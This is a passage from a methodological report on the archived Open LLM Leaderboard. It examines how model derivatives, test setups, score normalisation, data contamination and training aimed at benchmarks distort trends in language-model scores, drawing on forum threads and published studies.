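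The fine-tuned and merged models on the leaderboard are a very small sample of all such derivatives. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks derivatives alongside downloads as a sign of which open models developers build on. According to Hugging Face, the Qwen family alone had more than 113,000 derivatives by March 2026. Version 2 of the leaderboard had only 4,576 entries across all families, although many of the Qwen derivatives came out after the leaderboard closed.

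Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. A company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers counts the same as a student who tries it for an afternoon. Some downloads involve no user. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads OPT-125M, an old Meta model, whenever vLLM's developers run certain tests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reduces this problem in its main analysis by counting only downloads within a year of a model's creation, but this also excludes real use of older models.

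### Filters and weights

To deal with merges, Hugging Face staff asked submitters to tag them, and the leaderboard hid tagged merges by default. gate369, in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, objected that the same default hid deleted models and models that users had reported, which made merges look disreputable. A user in *Merge tags for MoE models* argued that the filter should also remove the three models then at the top, whose makers had combined existing models into a mixture of experts without training them. The European Open Source AI Index, a separate catalogue of open models, excludes merges. Its editors write that, as far as they can tell, people have mainly used merging to game leaderboards.

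The filter relies on tags that are sometimes wrong. Two of the Calcium-Opus models have the type "merge" but are separately marked as not merged. Users reported further cases in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, where staff replied that they would flag such models. Even with perfect tags, the filter would keep models fine-tuned from a merge. It would also discard merges that really are better than the models they combine.

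Keeping only official releases is a more drastic filter. It removes about nine tenths of the data, including most of the mediocre models that make the archive unusual, but the origins of the remaining models are much clearer. This choice can change results. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, training compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but 45% among the 122 from major developers. Official releases are not fully independent of one another either, because a company that releases one model in six sizes usually trains all six with similar data and methods.

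A researcher can instead keep one entry per base model, but must then choose which one. The base model itself may do badly on IFEval, whose format favors chat models. The best derivative's score overstates what a typical derivative achieves, and choosing at random adds noise. The researcher also has to know which entries belong together. Each Calcium-Opus row lists its own model as the base, so a script that groups rows by that field would count seven families where there is probably one. Jin and colleagues used both model names and the recorded lineage, which catches more of these cases but requires some guesswork.

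Entries can be weighted instead of discarded. If each entry in a family of m counts 1/m, every family has the same total weight. In the example with one family of 287, and with ρ still at 0.8, this raises the effective sample size from about 9 to 238. But the result is an average over families rather than entries, so an obscure base model that one hobbyist adapted counts as much as Llama 3. Weighting by downloads would better reflect the models people use, but the average would depend on a handful of them and on how well the counts exclude automatic downloads.

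A researcher can keep all entries in the regression and use clustered standard errors, which allow for correlated errors among entries in the same group. This corrects the overconfidence that comes from treating related entries as independent, but it does not change the estimate, so a popular family still dominates it. The method also becomes unreliable when there are few groups or when one is much larger than the rest.

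Mertens and colleagues cluster by developer. They count only 122 of their 809 models as the work of major developers, so a hobbyist's derivative of Llama apparently falls outside Meta's group, even though it shares Meta's pretraining. Clustering by base model would fit the problem better. For a trend in typical scores, the best choice is probably to cluster this way and weight model families equally, provided the researcher first corrects the models' lineage by hand.

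### The case for keeping derivatives

For some questions, derivatives are the most useful part of the archive, though all of these remedies treat them as a nuisance. They show how much additional training can improve a base model. A company tunes its official chat version for its own customers, and some of the hundreds of other people who fine-tune the model may bring out abilities that the company did not. Anyone who wants to know what a released model makes possible, whether useful or harmful, needs those attempts. For this reason, estimates of the capability boundary, a high quantile of the scores reached with a given amount of training compute, use derivatives.

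Jin and colleagues found that the best derivatives repeatedly matched or beat the official releases in every size class. They concluded that what open-weight models can do depends on the community's best versions, not just the initial releases. Hugging Face reported in January 2025 that community models with under 10 billion parameters reached average scores of up to 35, while the best models of any size scored around 45.

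Some of this advantage may not be real. The best of 287 attempts benefits more from luck than the best of 33, and a single official release gets only one try. Hugging Face also suggested that community models might do well because their makers had adapted them to the benchmarks. Such a gain is weak evidence of what a base model can do on other tasks.

The advantage of derivatives shrank as model size increased. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that large official releases were already closer to the best attainable performance. But fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model costs far more than fine-tuning a small one, so fewer people attempted it, and fewer attempts would also produce a smaller advantage. Comparing official releases with the best of, say, 20 randomly chosen derivatives in each size class would help separate the two explanations.

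## One test setup for every model

The leaderboard ran the same tests on official releases and hobbyists' derivatives under nearly the same conditions. This uniformity is the archive's main advantage over published scores, but it does not make every score fair. Even a perfectly uniform series of scores can overstate or understate progress.

### What the board held fixed

For version 1, Hugging Face ran every model through the same release of EleutherAI's evaluation harness on the same hardware. EleutherAI kept changing the harness, so users who ran a newer release got results that differed from the leaderboard's. For version 2, the two organisations wrote a dedicated set of task files, which EleutherAI's *Leaderboard evaluations* describes as "unchanging through time".

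These files fix the wording of each prompt, the solved examples and the scoring rule. For instance, every model gets the same three examples in the same order before each BBH question on a given task. A results file on Hugging Face, from a user's own run of the task files, also lists the settings for generating free text. The temperature is 0, so the model always continues with the most probable token, and it gets one attempt at each question. The output limit is 1,024 tokens for a MATH Level 5 problem and 1,280 for an IFEval prompt.

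Some conditions still varied, because submitters chose the numerical precision and whether to use a chat template. According to Hugging Face, results also shift slightly with the batch size, the number of questions the computer processes at once.

### Comparing probabilities and reading text

Four of the six version 2 tests scored models by likelihood, counting whichever listed answer the model rated most probable as its choice. A model therefore could not fail these questions by rambling or using the wrong format. In one of Hugging Face's illustrations, a model required to write its answer would produce "Zygote", which is not among the options, and get no point. Under likelihood scoring it gets the point because it ranks the right letter above the other three.

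*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of likelihood scoring. In symbol scoring, the prompt lists the options and the harness compares the probabilities of their labels, such as A to D. Hybrid scoring uses the same prompt but compares the probabilities of the answer texts. Cloze scoring also compares the answer texts, but the prompt omits the list of options. Version 1 of the leaderboard used cloze scoring for ARC and, after the correction in 2023, symbol scoring for MMLU.

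The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to score lower. Suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and another has four with 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The products are 0.20 and 0.17, so the short answer scores higher. If the harness instead averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, the results are −0.80 and −0.45, and the long answer scores higher. The harness calls accuracy with a length correction "normalised accuracy", which is unrelated to the normalised scores in the leaderboard's table. The length correction makes no difference on GPQA, where the options are labels of equal length.

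IFEval and MATH Level 5 scored generated text. This is closer to how people use models, but it makes the score depend on when the model stops writing and whether the software can find the answer in the text.

### The same MMLU questions, three sets of scores

The LLaMA episode of 2023 is the best argument for a uniform setup. Hugging Face ran three implementations of MMLU on eight models. Six of them are shown here, with the percentage of correct answers:

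| Model | Original code (probabilities of letters) | HELM (written letter) | Board's harness at the time (probabilities of full answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B beat LLaMA 65B by 4 points on the board's harness but lost to it by 8 under the original code, so comparing scores from different sources was unreliable. Closed models had similar mismatches. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that Google's paper on Gemini gave an MMLU score of 71.8%, while outside researchers measured 65.2% with the same number of solved examples. Developers often published too little about their prompts for anyone to find the cause.

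The table also shows that measured progress depends on the test setup, even when every model is tested the same way. Between GPT-NeoX-20B, released in early 2022, and LLaMA 65B, released a year later, the improvement is 37 points under the original code and 15 under the board's harness. The board's harness lowered the scores of the strongest models and raised those of the weakest, so adding a constant to one column would not produce another.

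Under the original code, the weak models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give. They may have known some of the answers, but they probably had not learned to answer with a letter. If so, part of the 37 points is progress in taking multiple-choice tests.

Even with the code version known, exact reproduction was sometimes difficult. A user in *Opensource the evaluation code* reported replicating the board's LLaMA results perfectly. But win7785, in *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, ran LLaMA 7B with the version the maintainers named and got 35.6% on MMLU, while the board had shown 38.3%. A difference of two or three points between the archive and a new run therefore need not mean that anything is wrong with the model.

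### Models that the setup penalised

Some rules hurt certain kinds of model far more than others. The clearest case is GSM8K, the set of arithmetic word problems in version 1, where the harness stopped a model's answer at the first colon. It would have cut off an answer that began "Let's work through this step by step:" before the model wrote a number. Hugging Face found models, mostly from 01.AI, that had scored 0 on GSM8K and then did decently on the much harder MATH Level 5. GSM8K was one of six tests, so a model that scored 0 instead of 60 lost 10 points from its average.

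Version 2 removed that rule, but its MATH test had a similar flaw. The software looked for a sentence beginning "Final Answer: The final answer is". In the thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, ChuckMcSneed pointed out that the model scored much lower on MATH than its own base model. A maintainer confirmed that answers in any other format did not count, even if they were correct. SandInTheDunes raised the same issue in another thread, *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, and learned that Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models had it too.

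A mathematics test should not depend on answer format, although the maintainers could reasonably reply that the four solved examples in the prompt show the required format. They later changed their minds. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) calls the old evaluation "broken" and reports that the company re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted by then with better answer-checking software. Copies of the table from before 14 February 2025 contain the old MATH scores. These mainly penalise chat models, including some of the best on the board, and so understate the recent frontier in mathematics.

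#### Chat templates

Version 1 gave every model plain text, without chat templates. *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (Towards Data Science, 2024) explains that people often blame poor performance on a missing template. Version 1 scores for chat models may therefore be too low, by an amount that differs from model to model. Hugging Face added templates in June 2024.

Templates could also sharply lower a score. In *State of Open LLM Leaderboard v2 evals and Reproduciblity Issues*, pankajmathur, the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model orca_mini_v6_8b, reported that someone else had submitted it with the template switched on. Its normalised score on MMLU-Pro was 1.4. When pankajmathur ran the same test without the template, the model got 35.6% of the answers right, or 28.5 after normalisation. On IFEval the leaderboard showed 1.1, while the developer's two accuracy figures average 39.

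A maintainer replied that the developer's command had left out a setting for how the solved examples are presented. The missing setting cannot explain the IFEval result, because IFEval has no solved examples. More likely, the template was faulty or did not match the model's training. The maintainers declined to change the request files of models they had already tested, so the developer planned to submit those models again.

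The archive may contain many milder cases. In *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation*, Etherll asked to undo a second run that used the template because the scores had dropped. The board only counted the most recent run, so changing the template setting alone could change a model's entry. The summary table records whether each run used a template, which can help researchers find suspicious entries, especially models that score near zero on every test while related models do well.

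#### IFEval

Hugging Face acknowledges that IFEval's format favors chat models. A base model continues text, so it may well respond to "Write a letter without using commas" with another instruction instead of a letter. A low score then reflects a lack of chat training more than a lack of ability.

IFEval is one of six tests in the average, but it often contributes much more than a sixth of a model's total. Llama 2 7B averages 8.7, with 25.2 on IFEval and between 1.2 and 10.4 on each of the other five. IFEval supplies almost half of its total, even though the test puts base models like this one at a disadvantage. Among weak models, IFEval largely determines the ranking by average. If chat models make up a growing share of submissions, the average will rise even without any improvement in models' knowledge or reasoning.

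The bias can also run the other way. The chat version of Llama 3 70B scored 4.9 on GPQA, the test of expert-level science, while the base model scored 19.7. Hugging Face wondered whether fine-tuning had damaged the model's knowledge, but the test setup could also be the cause. The GPQA prompt includes no solved examples, and the harness reads the probabilities the model gives to "(A)" through "(D)" at the start of its answer. A chat model that normally opens with a sentence of explanation may give the four labels similar probabilities at that point.

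#### Models that reason at length

The output limits suited the models of early 2024. A limit of 1,024 tokens leaves room for roughly 700 words, enough for an ordinary worked solution. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) lists the settings that developers of open-weight reasoning models used on AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek gave its 1.5-billion-parameter model a limit of 32,768 tokens, 32 times the board's. It also used a temperature of 0.6 and averaged over 64 attempts per problem. Under the board's settings, the harness could cut off a reasoning model that was on its way to the right answer and mark it wrong.

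On the multiple-choice tests, no model could write out any reasoning, even though others had partly designed these tests to require it. Earlier models had failed to beat the average human rater on any of the 23 BBH tasks. The BBH paper's abstract reports that OpenAI's Codex beat the average rater on 17 of them once it could reason in writing, and that testing without written reasoning "substantially underestimates" what models can do. The MMLU-Pro paper likewise reports that models did better when they reasoned first, unlike on the original MMLU.

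The BBH paper also found tasks on which larger models did no better than small ones when answering directly, but clearly better when they wrote out their reasoning. On such a task, leaderboard scores could stay flat while the models' usable ability rose. The scores therefore probably understate progress in reasoning, especially towards the end of the series, when developers were training models specifically to reason at length.

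### How much small format changes matter

The rules discussed above look faulty in hindsight, but rankings can also shift under changes that should not matter. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models on MMLU with the EleutherAI harness, in more than 22 settings, and some models moved by up to eight places in the rankings.

When researchers shuffled the order of the answers in one experiment, Yi-6B's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 33.0%, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B's chat version rose from 31.6% to 37.6%, and five of the 11 models changed rank. They tested only three subjects, where they had checked by hand that no answer referred to another by its position. These subjects have about 300 questions in all, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

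Another experiment used all 14,042 questions and always put the right answer in the same position. The results show how strongly some models prefer a particular position or letter:

| Model | Normal order | Right answer always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 61.1 | 41.8 | 62.2 | 75.1 | 57.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6 | 52.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 60.4 |
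| Yi-34B | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 |

No real test puts every right answer under A, so these swings of up to 43 points are much larger than the error in a normal MMLU score. They matter because an answer that comes from a bias toward A doesn't measure what the model knows. Of these four models, Yi-34B has the highest normal score and one of the smallest swings. If stronger models are generally less biased toward particular letters, part of a rising trend in scores comes from the decline in that bias.

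Replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols and switching to cloze scoring also reordered the models. Yi-6B dropped from third place to seventh or eighth under these changes, while Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B moved at most two places. Alzahrani and colleagues suspected that Yi-6B had overfitted to the benchmark's style, but could not check this without its training data.

The rankings barely changed when the researchers removed the subject's name from the instructions, ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", or replaced the solved examples with trivial ones or ones from a different subject. The exact wording of the board's prompts is therefore a smaller worry than its scoring method. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring, which reduced the preference for particular positions, though they concede that it doesn't make rankings fully stable.

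Version 2 scores should be somewhat less sensitive to the test setup than version 1 scores. MMLU-Pro's creators tried 24 prompt styles and found that scores varied by about 2%, compared with 4–5% on MMLU. But reasoning models brought new sources of variation. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) examined DeepSeek's small R1 models, others fine-tuned from them, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. It found that subtle differences in test conditions changed results substantially, making claimed improvements hard to reproduce. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found no common standard for software or sampling settings. With the leaderboard closed, developers of these models each chose their own setup, much as developers had before 2023.

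### From raw to normalised scores

A model that guesses on a test with two options gets about 50% right, while one that guesses on MMLU-Pro gets about 10%. Version 2 corrected for this with the formula

normalised score = 100 × (raw − chance) / (100 − chance),

and set any negative result to 0. Here "chance" is the percentage that random guessing would give. Llama 2 7B answered 18.6% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so its normalised score is 100 × 8.6 / 90 = 9.6. Scores on IFEval and MATH Level 5 stay as they are, because chance is 0.

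The formula adjusts for correct guesses. Suppose a model can answer 40% of MMLU-Pro questions and guesses at random on the rest. It gets another 6% right by chance, for a total of 46%. The normalised score is 100 × (46 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 40, the share it can answer without guessing. Real models may also rule out some options or favour a wrong one, so the score only approximates that share.

Normalising can reverse a ranking, as an example from Hugging Face shows. Two models take one free-text test and one multiple-choice test with two options:

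| | Free text | Multiple choice, raw | Raw average | Multiple choice, normalised | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 52 | 26 | 4 | 2 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 25 | 0 | 5 |

Model A's 52 normalises to 100 × 2 / 50 = 4, and Model B's 40 normalises to 0 because it is below the chance score of 50. A leads on raw scores only because its 52, which is close to chance, is higher than B's unlucky 40. Hugging Face's text gives normalised multiple-choice scores of 0 for A and "around 1" for B. The formula cannot produce those scores, but Hugging Face is right that B comes out ahead overall.

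The board normalised each part of a multi-part test separately, then averaged the results. A maintainer explained this in *Raw results to normalized results* to Ilyasch2, who had been unable to work out the procedure from the published scores. MuSR, for example, has three parts, whose questions have two, five and three answer options. The model in the results file mentioned earlier got 54.0%, 30.9% and 30.4% on them, which normalise to 8.0, 13.6 and 0, so its MuSR score is 7.2. Without the floor at 0, the third part would count as −4.4 and the score would be 5.7.

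The floor slightly raises weak models' average scores, because it lifts unlucky results to 0 and leaves lucky ones unchanged. A model guessing at random on MuSR's 250 two-option questions would typically score within about 3 points of 50%, or within 6 points of 0 after normalisation. Half the time it would fall below chance and get 0, and its average score would be about 2.5. Across all of MuSR, random guessing would average nearly 2. Llama 2 7B's published score of 3.8 is therefore only weak evidence that it can solve such problems. The floor also hides some differences between weak models, since every result below chance becomes 0. In a user's copy of the table on Hugging Face, raw GPQA scores go down to 21%, but the normalised ones stop at 0.

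The board also wrongly assumed that every MMLU-Pro question has ten options. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic noticed that about 17% have between three and nine. Depending on how many options those questions have, random guessing would get between 10.2% and 14% of answers right, for a normalized score of up to 4.4. The maintainers agreed and asked for help with a fix, but later closed the thread for inactivity. The error shrinks as scores rise, so it makes progress look slightly too slow.

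IFEval needed no correction for chance, but the harness reports two scores for it: the share of individual instructions that a model obeys and the share of prompts in which it obeys all of them. Users in *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores* worked out that the board apparently averaged the two. Llama 2 7B scores 31.9% and 18.5%, which average to its published score of 25.2.

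In *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*, a maintainer confirmed to Abulaphia that all version 1 scores are raw. An average of 50 therefore includes a good deal of credit for guessing on version 1, and much less on version 2.

### No credit for admitting ignorance

On the multiple-choice tests of version 2, a model could not decline to answer, because the harness always recorded the most probable option as its answer. On the MATH test it could write "I don't know", but this scored 0, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing therefore never scored worse than abstaining and sometimes scored better. Normalisation doesn't change this, since it subtracts the same amount for chance whether or not a model guesses.

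The leaderboard therefore cannot distinguish a model that expresses uncertainty when it lacks an answer from one that confidently gives a false answer. Two models with the same score may differ greatly in how far users can trust them, and developers gained nothing in the ranking by training a model to express uncertainty. Rising scores show that models answered more questions correctly, but not that they became more reliable on the questions they could not answer. Penalizing wrong answers would be one remedy, but the test would also have to let models abstain.

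### Uniform scores and best scores

The leaderboard's score measures how well a model does in one setup. A developer usually reports something closer to the best score the model can reach, with a suitable prompt, enough room to reason and a parser that recognises its answers. Developers can report that score honestly, and it may be more useful to a user who is willing to set the model up properly.

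The choice between uniform and best obtainable scores affects a trend only if the gap between them changes. Suppose the fixed setup lowers a typical model's score by 3 points at the start of a period and by 10 at the end, because newer models rely more on chat templates and written reasoning. If the best obtainable score rises by 20 points, the uniform score rises by only 13. Best scores can overstate progress, because if developers put more work into prompts each year, reported scores will rise even when the models stay the same.

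Uniform scores are better for comparing similar models over a short period, for example to see how much training compute matters among base models released in the same year. The setup then lowers most of their scores by a similar amount. Best scores are more suitable for estimating what the best models could do at a given date, provided that developers disclose the setup. Mixing the two in one series is risky, because the switch from one to the other can look like progress.

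One compromise is to run every model in the same few setups, such as with and without a chat template and with a short and a long output limit, and take its best result. Every model then gets the same opportunities without having to fit a single format. The board's maintainers planned a step in this direction. They told Etherll they would record runs with and without the template separately.

Researchers can still retest the archived models in a different setup, because most of them remain available to download. Testing just a few dozen early and late models in both the leaderboard's setup and a more favorable one would show whether the fixed setup lowered scores more for later models, and roughly how much to adjust the trend.

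## Training aimed at the tests

Even when the test setup is fair, later models can score higher merely because developers prepared them for the tests. The most obvious case is contamination, as when a model's training data includes MMLU questions or near copies of them. A subtler case is training on the test task, in which a developer trains a model on material similar to the test questions, such as 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources, but not on the test questions themselves.

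Researchers agree that test questions should never be in the training data. They are less sure about practice for the tests, which filters that remove test questions don't prevent. Both distort trends by raising scores more than the ability the test is supposed to measure. Both probably increase over time, as copies of an old test spread across the web and developers learn which tests get attention.

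### Contamination on the board

Hugging Face considered TruthfulQA and GSM8K the two worst-affected tests. The forum thread *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* shows how TruthfulQA questions got into training data. Two popular fine-tuning datasets included prompts from the test. Users listed ten models in the top 20 that seemed to derive from these datasets, though two turned out to use a cleaned copy. A maintainer ran a detection tool, confirmed the contamination, and said the leaderboard would flag such models.

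Most of the listed models had inherited the problem from the models they were built on. LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO was fine-tuned on one of the datasets, trinity-v1 was a merge that included LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, and go-bruins-v2.1.1 was built on trinity-v1. Because people preferred to merge high-scoring models, a model with an inflated score was more likely to be used in later models.

The flags in the archive mark only some of the contaminated models, so a researcher who drops the flagged ones will still have others in the data. The detection tool needed word probabilities that the board had not saved, and the maintainers said that testing every model would take too much computing.

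In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) looked for inflated scores rather than leaked questions. Their method compares a model's score on a test with its score on a similar reference test, using other models to correct for any difference in difficulty. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference test, which would normally correspond to 37% on the original. It scores 72% on the original, which is 35 points too high.

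The choice of reference test determines what the method can detect. Rephrased versions of the original questions expose a model that has memorised their wording, while new questions of the same kind expose one that has learned only the original answers. A different test of the same skill can also expose a model that has adapted to one test's style. Dekoninck and colleagues call all three contamination, so their definition includes some training on the test task.

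A study examined the three best 7-billion-parameter models on the leaderboard on 4 May 2024. All three scored about 7 points too high on GSM8K, judging by their results on new questions of the same kind. Judging by their results on different tests of the same skill, they scored over 10 points too high on GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC.

The 7 points are the better evidence. Different tests can favour different models for reasons other than training aimed at them. Microsoft's small Phi-2, for example, scored 39 points too high on GSM8K relative to the reference test, probably because it could write out its working on GSM8K but not on the reference test. Keeping only official releases would not remove the problem, since Mistral 7B, an official release, scored about 8 points higher on GSM8K than on new questions of the same kind.

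### Near copies that filters miss

Developers usually remove training text that shares long strings of characters or words with a test question, but this misses reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items with the same content as questions in two programming tests. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches they found.

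They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in a set from MuSR, one of the version 2 tests. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. When they mixed reworded questions into the training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of how often near copies occur naturally, accuracy on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

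This shows how easily a MuSR score can rise, but not that real scores had risen this way. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies of MuSR questions in the Olmo 3 data they searched. They also found that the skill did not carry over to a separate set of detective puzzles. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those puzzles to begin with, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up.

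### The 56-model experiment

In late 2023, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that amount to training on the test task. Alibaba included instruction data, which pairs requests with good responses, in the pretraining of its Qwen models. Stability AI rewrote some of its pretraining text to look more like questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures did best on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) went further and selected pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples.

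Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much of the progress in scores such practice might explain. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and known amounts of training data, and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K just as version 1 of the leaderboard did. They compared models trained before and after November 2023 by fitting

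A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is a model's accuracy and C is its training compute. Below the threshold c, accuracy is r, the level expected from random guessing. Above it, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. The other terms cancel when comparing newer and older models with the same compute, so θ is how much more accurate the newer models are on average.

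That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Someone reading the raw scores would conclude that developers had become much better at turning compute into ability.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The gap between older and newer models shrank to 0.5 points on each test, and on MMLU the older models were slightly ahead. Many of the older models had been guessing and gained ten points or more after the fine-tuning, while the newer ones gained little.

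The result held when the researchers moved the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024. To check whether the fine-tuning settings had favoured older models, they gave each newer model its best learning rate. This moved the MMLU gap from 0.5 points in favour of older models to 0.5 points in favour of newer ones.

#### Recreating the lead in older models

To test whether practice could explain the newer models' lead, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to reproduce it using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each on the practice material and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. Fine-tuning both groups further cut the difference to 0.6 points.

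They also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only compute and score. On GSM8K, it was 74% accurate. When the older models had practice, its accuracy fell to 52.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

#### Changing the form of the question

A second experiment changed the format of two tests, ARC and HellaSwag, instead of changing the models. Version 1 used cloze scoring for both, so the prompt did not list the answer options, and newer models had no significant lead at equal compute. When the researchers rewrote both tests as lettered multiple-choice questions like those in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. The gaps fell to 1.4 and 0.9 after the models were trained on the MMLU material.

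Removing the list of options also shrank the newer models' lead on MMLU, from about 7 points to an insignificant 0.8. The newer models apparently knew no more than the older ones but were better at choosing among lettered options.

This is good evidence that contamination was not the main cause on MMLU, since a memorised fact should help with or without the answer options. It does not rule out that some models had memorised questions along with their answer letters. It also does not apply to GSM8K, which has no options to remove, so contamination may account for part of the 19 points there.

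The finding also affects trends in the version 1 average, which combined tests in both forms. At equal compute, progress looks rapid on MMLU and almost absent on ARC, and this difference comes largely from how the harness presented the questions.

### Version 2 tests and chat models

Among the version 2 tests, Hugging Face considered GPQA safe from contamination because access to the questions is restricted, and MuSR because it was new. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran five of the six tests on the same models, leaving out IFEval because it suits chat models. Newer models had a significant lead on every one:

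| Test | Gap at equal compute (points) | Gap after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

So training aimed at a new test can raise scores even if none of its questions have leaked. But the correction worked less well here than on version 1. The gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 remained significant. The gap on BBH was no longer significant, but it was still larger than the one on MATH.

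One explanation is that the practice material, reused from the first experiment, did not suit these tests. Most of its multiple-choice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro has ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was not significant. The other explanation, which the experiment cannot rule out, is that newer models really were somewhat better at hard questions. The results for MuSR and GPQA are also weaker evidence than they appear, because most of these models scored close to chance on both, leaving little lead for practice to remove.

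Chat models followed the same pattern. Among 36 of them, the newer models' lead shrank from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K after the extra training. The paper suggests that makers of early chat models cared more about pleasing users than about benchmarks, and that this changed over the next year and a half.

### What equal scores after practice leave open

The experiment supports the claim that newer models had practised more, but that practice can still benefit users. Most people who download a model don't fine-tune it on 600,000 problems before using it, so they are better off if the developer has already done that work and the model solves more word problems as a result. This applies more to GSM8K than to MMLU, because people want models to solve arithmetic problems, but few need one to answer multiple-choice questions.

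Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't object to practice either. They compare it to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban such training, and it became normal. The researchers want to give every model the same preparation, so that a comparison reflects something other than preparation.

The regression also does not measure reductions in running cost, which matter to users. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B took similar amounts of training compute and performed about equally well, so the regression shows no progress between them, even though the newer Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of the parameters and is far cheaper to run.

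#### The causal assumptions

The researchers need a causal model to claim that training aimed at the tests caused the lead. They assume that a language model's date affects both its compute and how much of this training it had, that compute may also affect the amount of this training, and that all three affect accuracy. Nobody can observe how much of this training a model had, so fine-tuning is supposed to make the amount equal for every model.

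That works only if extra practice stops helping beyond some point. Otherwise a newer model would still be ahead after the fine-tuning, because it started with more practice. The fine-tuning must also have much the same effect as practice that developers mix into pretraining. The equal scores on MMLU and GSM8K and the classifier's failure to tell the groups apart support these assumptions but don't prove them.

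Under this model, practice accounts for 7.1 points of the newer models' lead on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. The rest of the lead is estimated at −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). This leaves little room for other improvements on MMLU, but is compatible with a further real gain of up to about 6 points on GSM8K.

#### What the correction may erase

Fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as reveal one the model already has. Suppose a newer model scores 50 on a mathematics test and an older one scores 30, and that 5 of the 20 points between them come from familiarity with the format and 15 from better mathematics. If both models are fine-tuned on 600,000 worked problems that teach both the format and the mathematics, both might score 55. The gap would then be zero, as it would be if all 20 points had come from familiarity with the format.

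For MMLU, the version without answer options is evidence against this, because it removed the lead without any extra training, but GSM8K has no such check. Better training data is also one of the main ways developers get more out of a given amount of compute, so a correction that gives every model the same data may remove some real algorithmic progress.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much newer models had improved on the best accuracy available at each level of compute. After they corrected for training aimed at the tests, the improvement shrank to about a sixth of its raw size on MMLU and about a fifth on GSM8K. The raw figure probably overstates the gain in general ability and the corrected one may understate it, so a careful estimate would include both.

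### Fine-tuning every model before testing

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned the correction into a general method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 benchmarks, making 1,464 fine-tuning runs in all. The resulting scores measure what they call a model's potential, rather than its performance before this fine-tuning.

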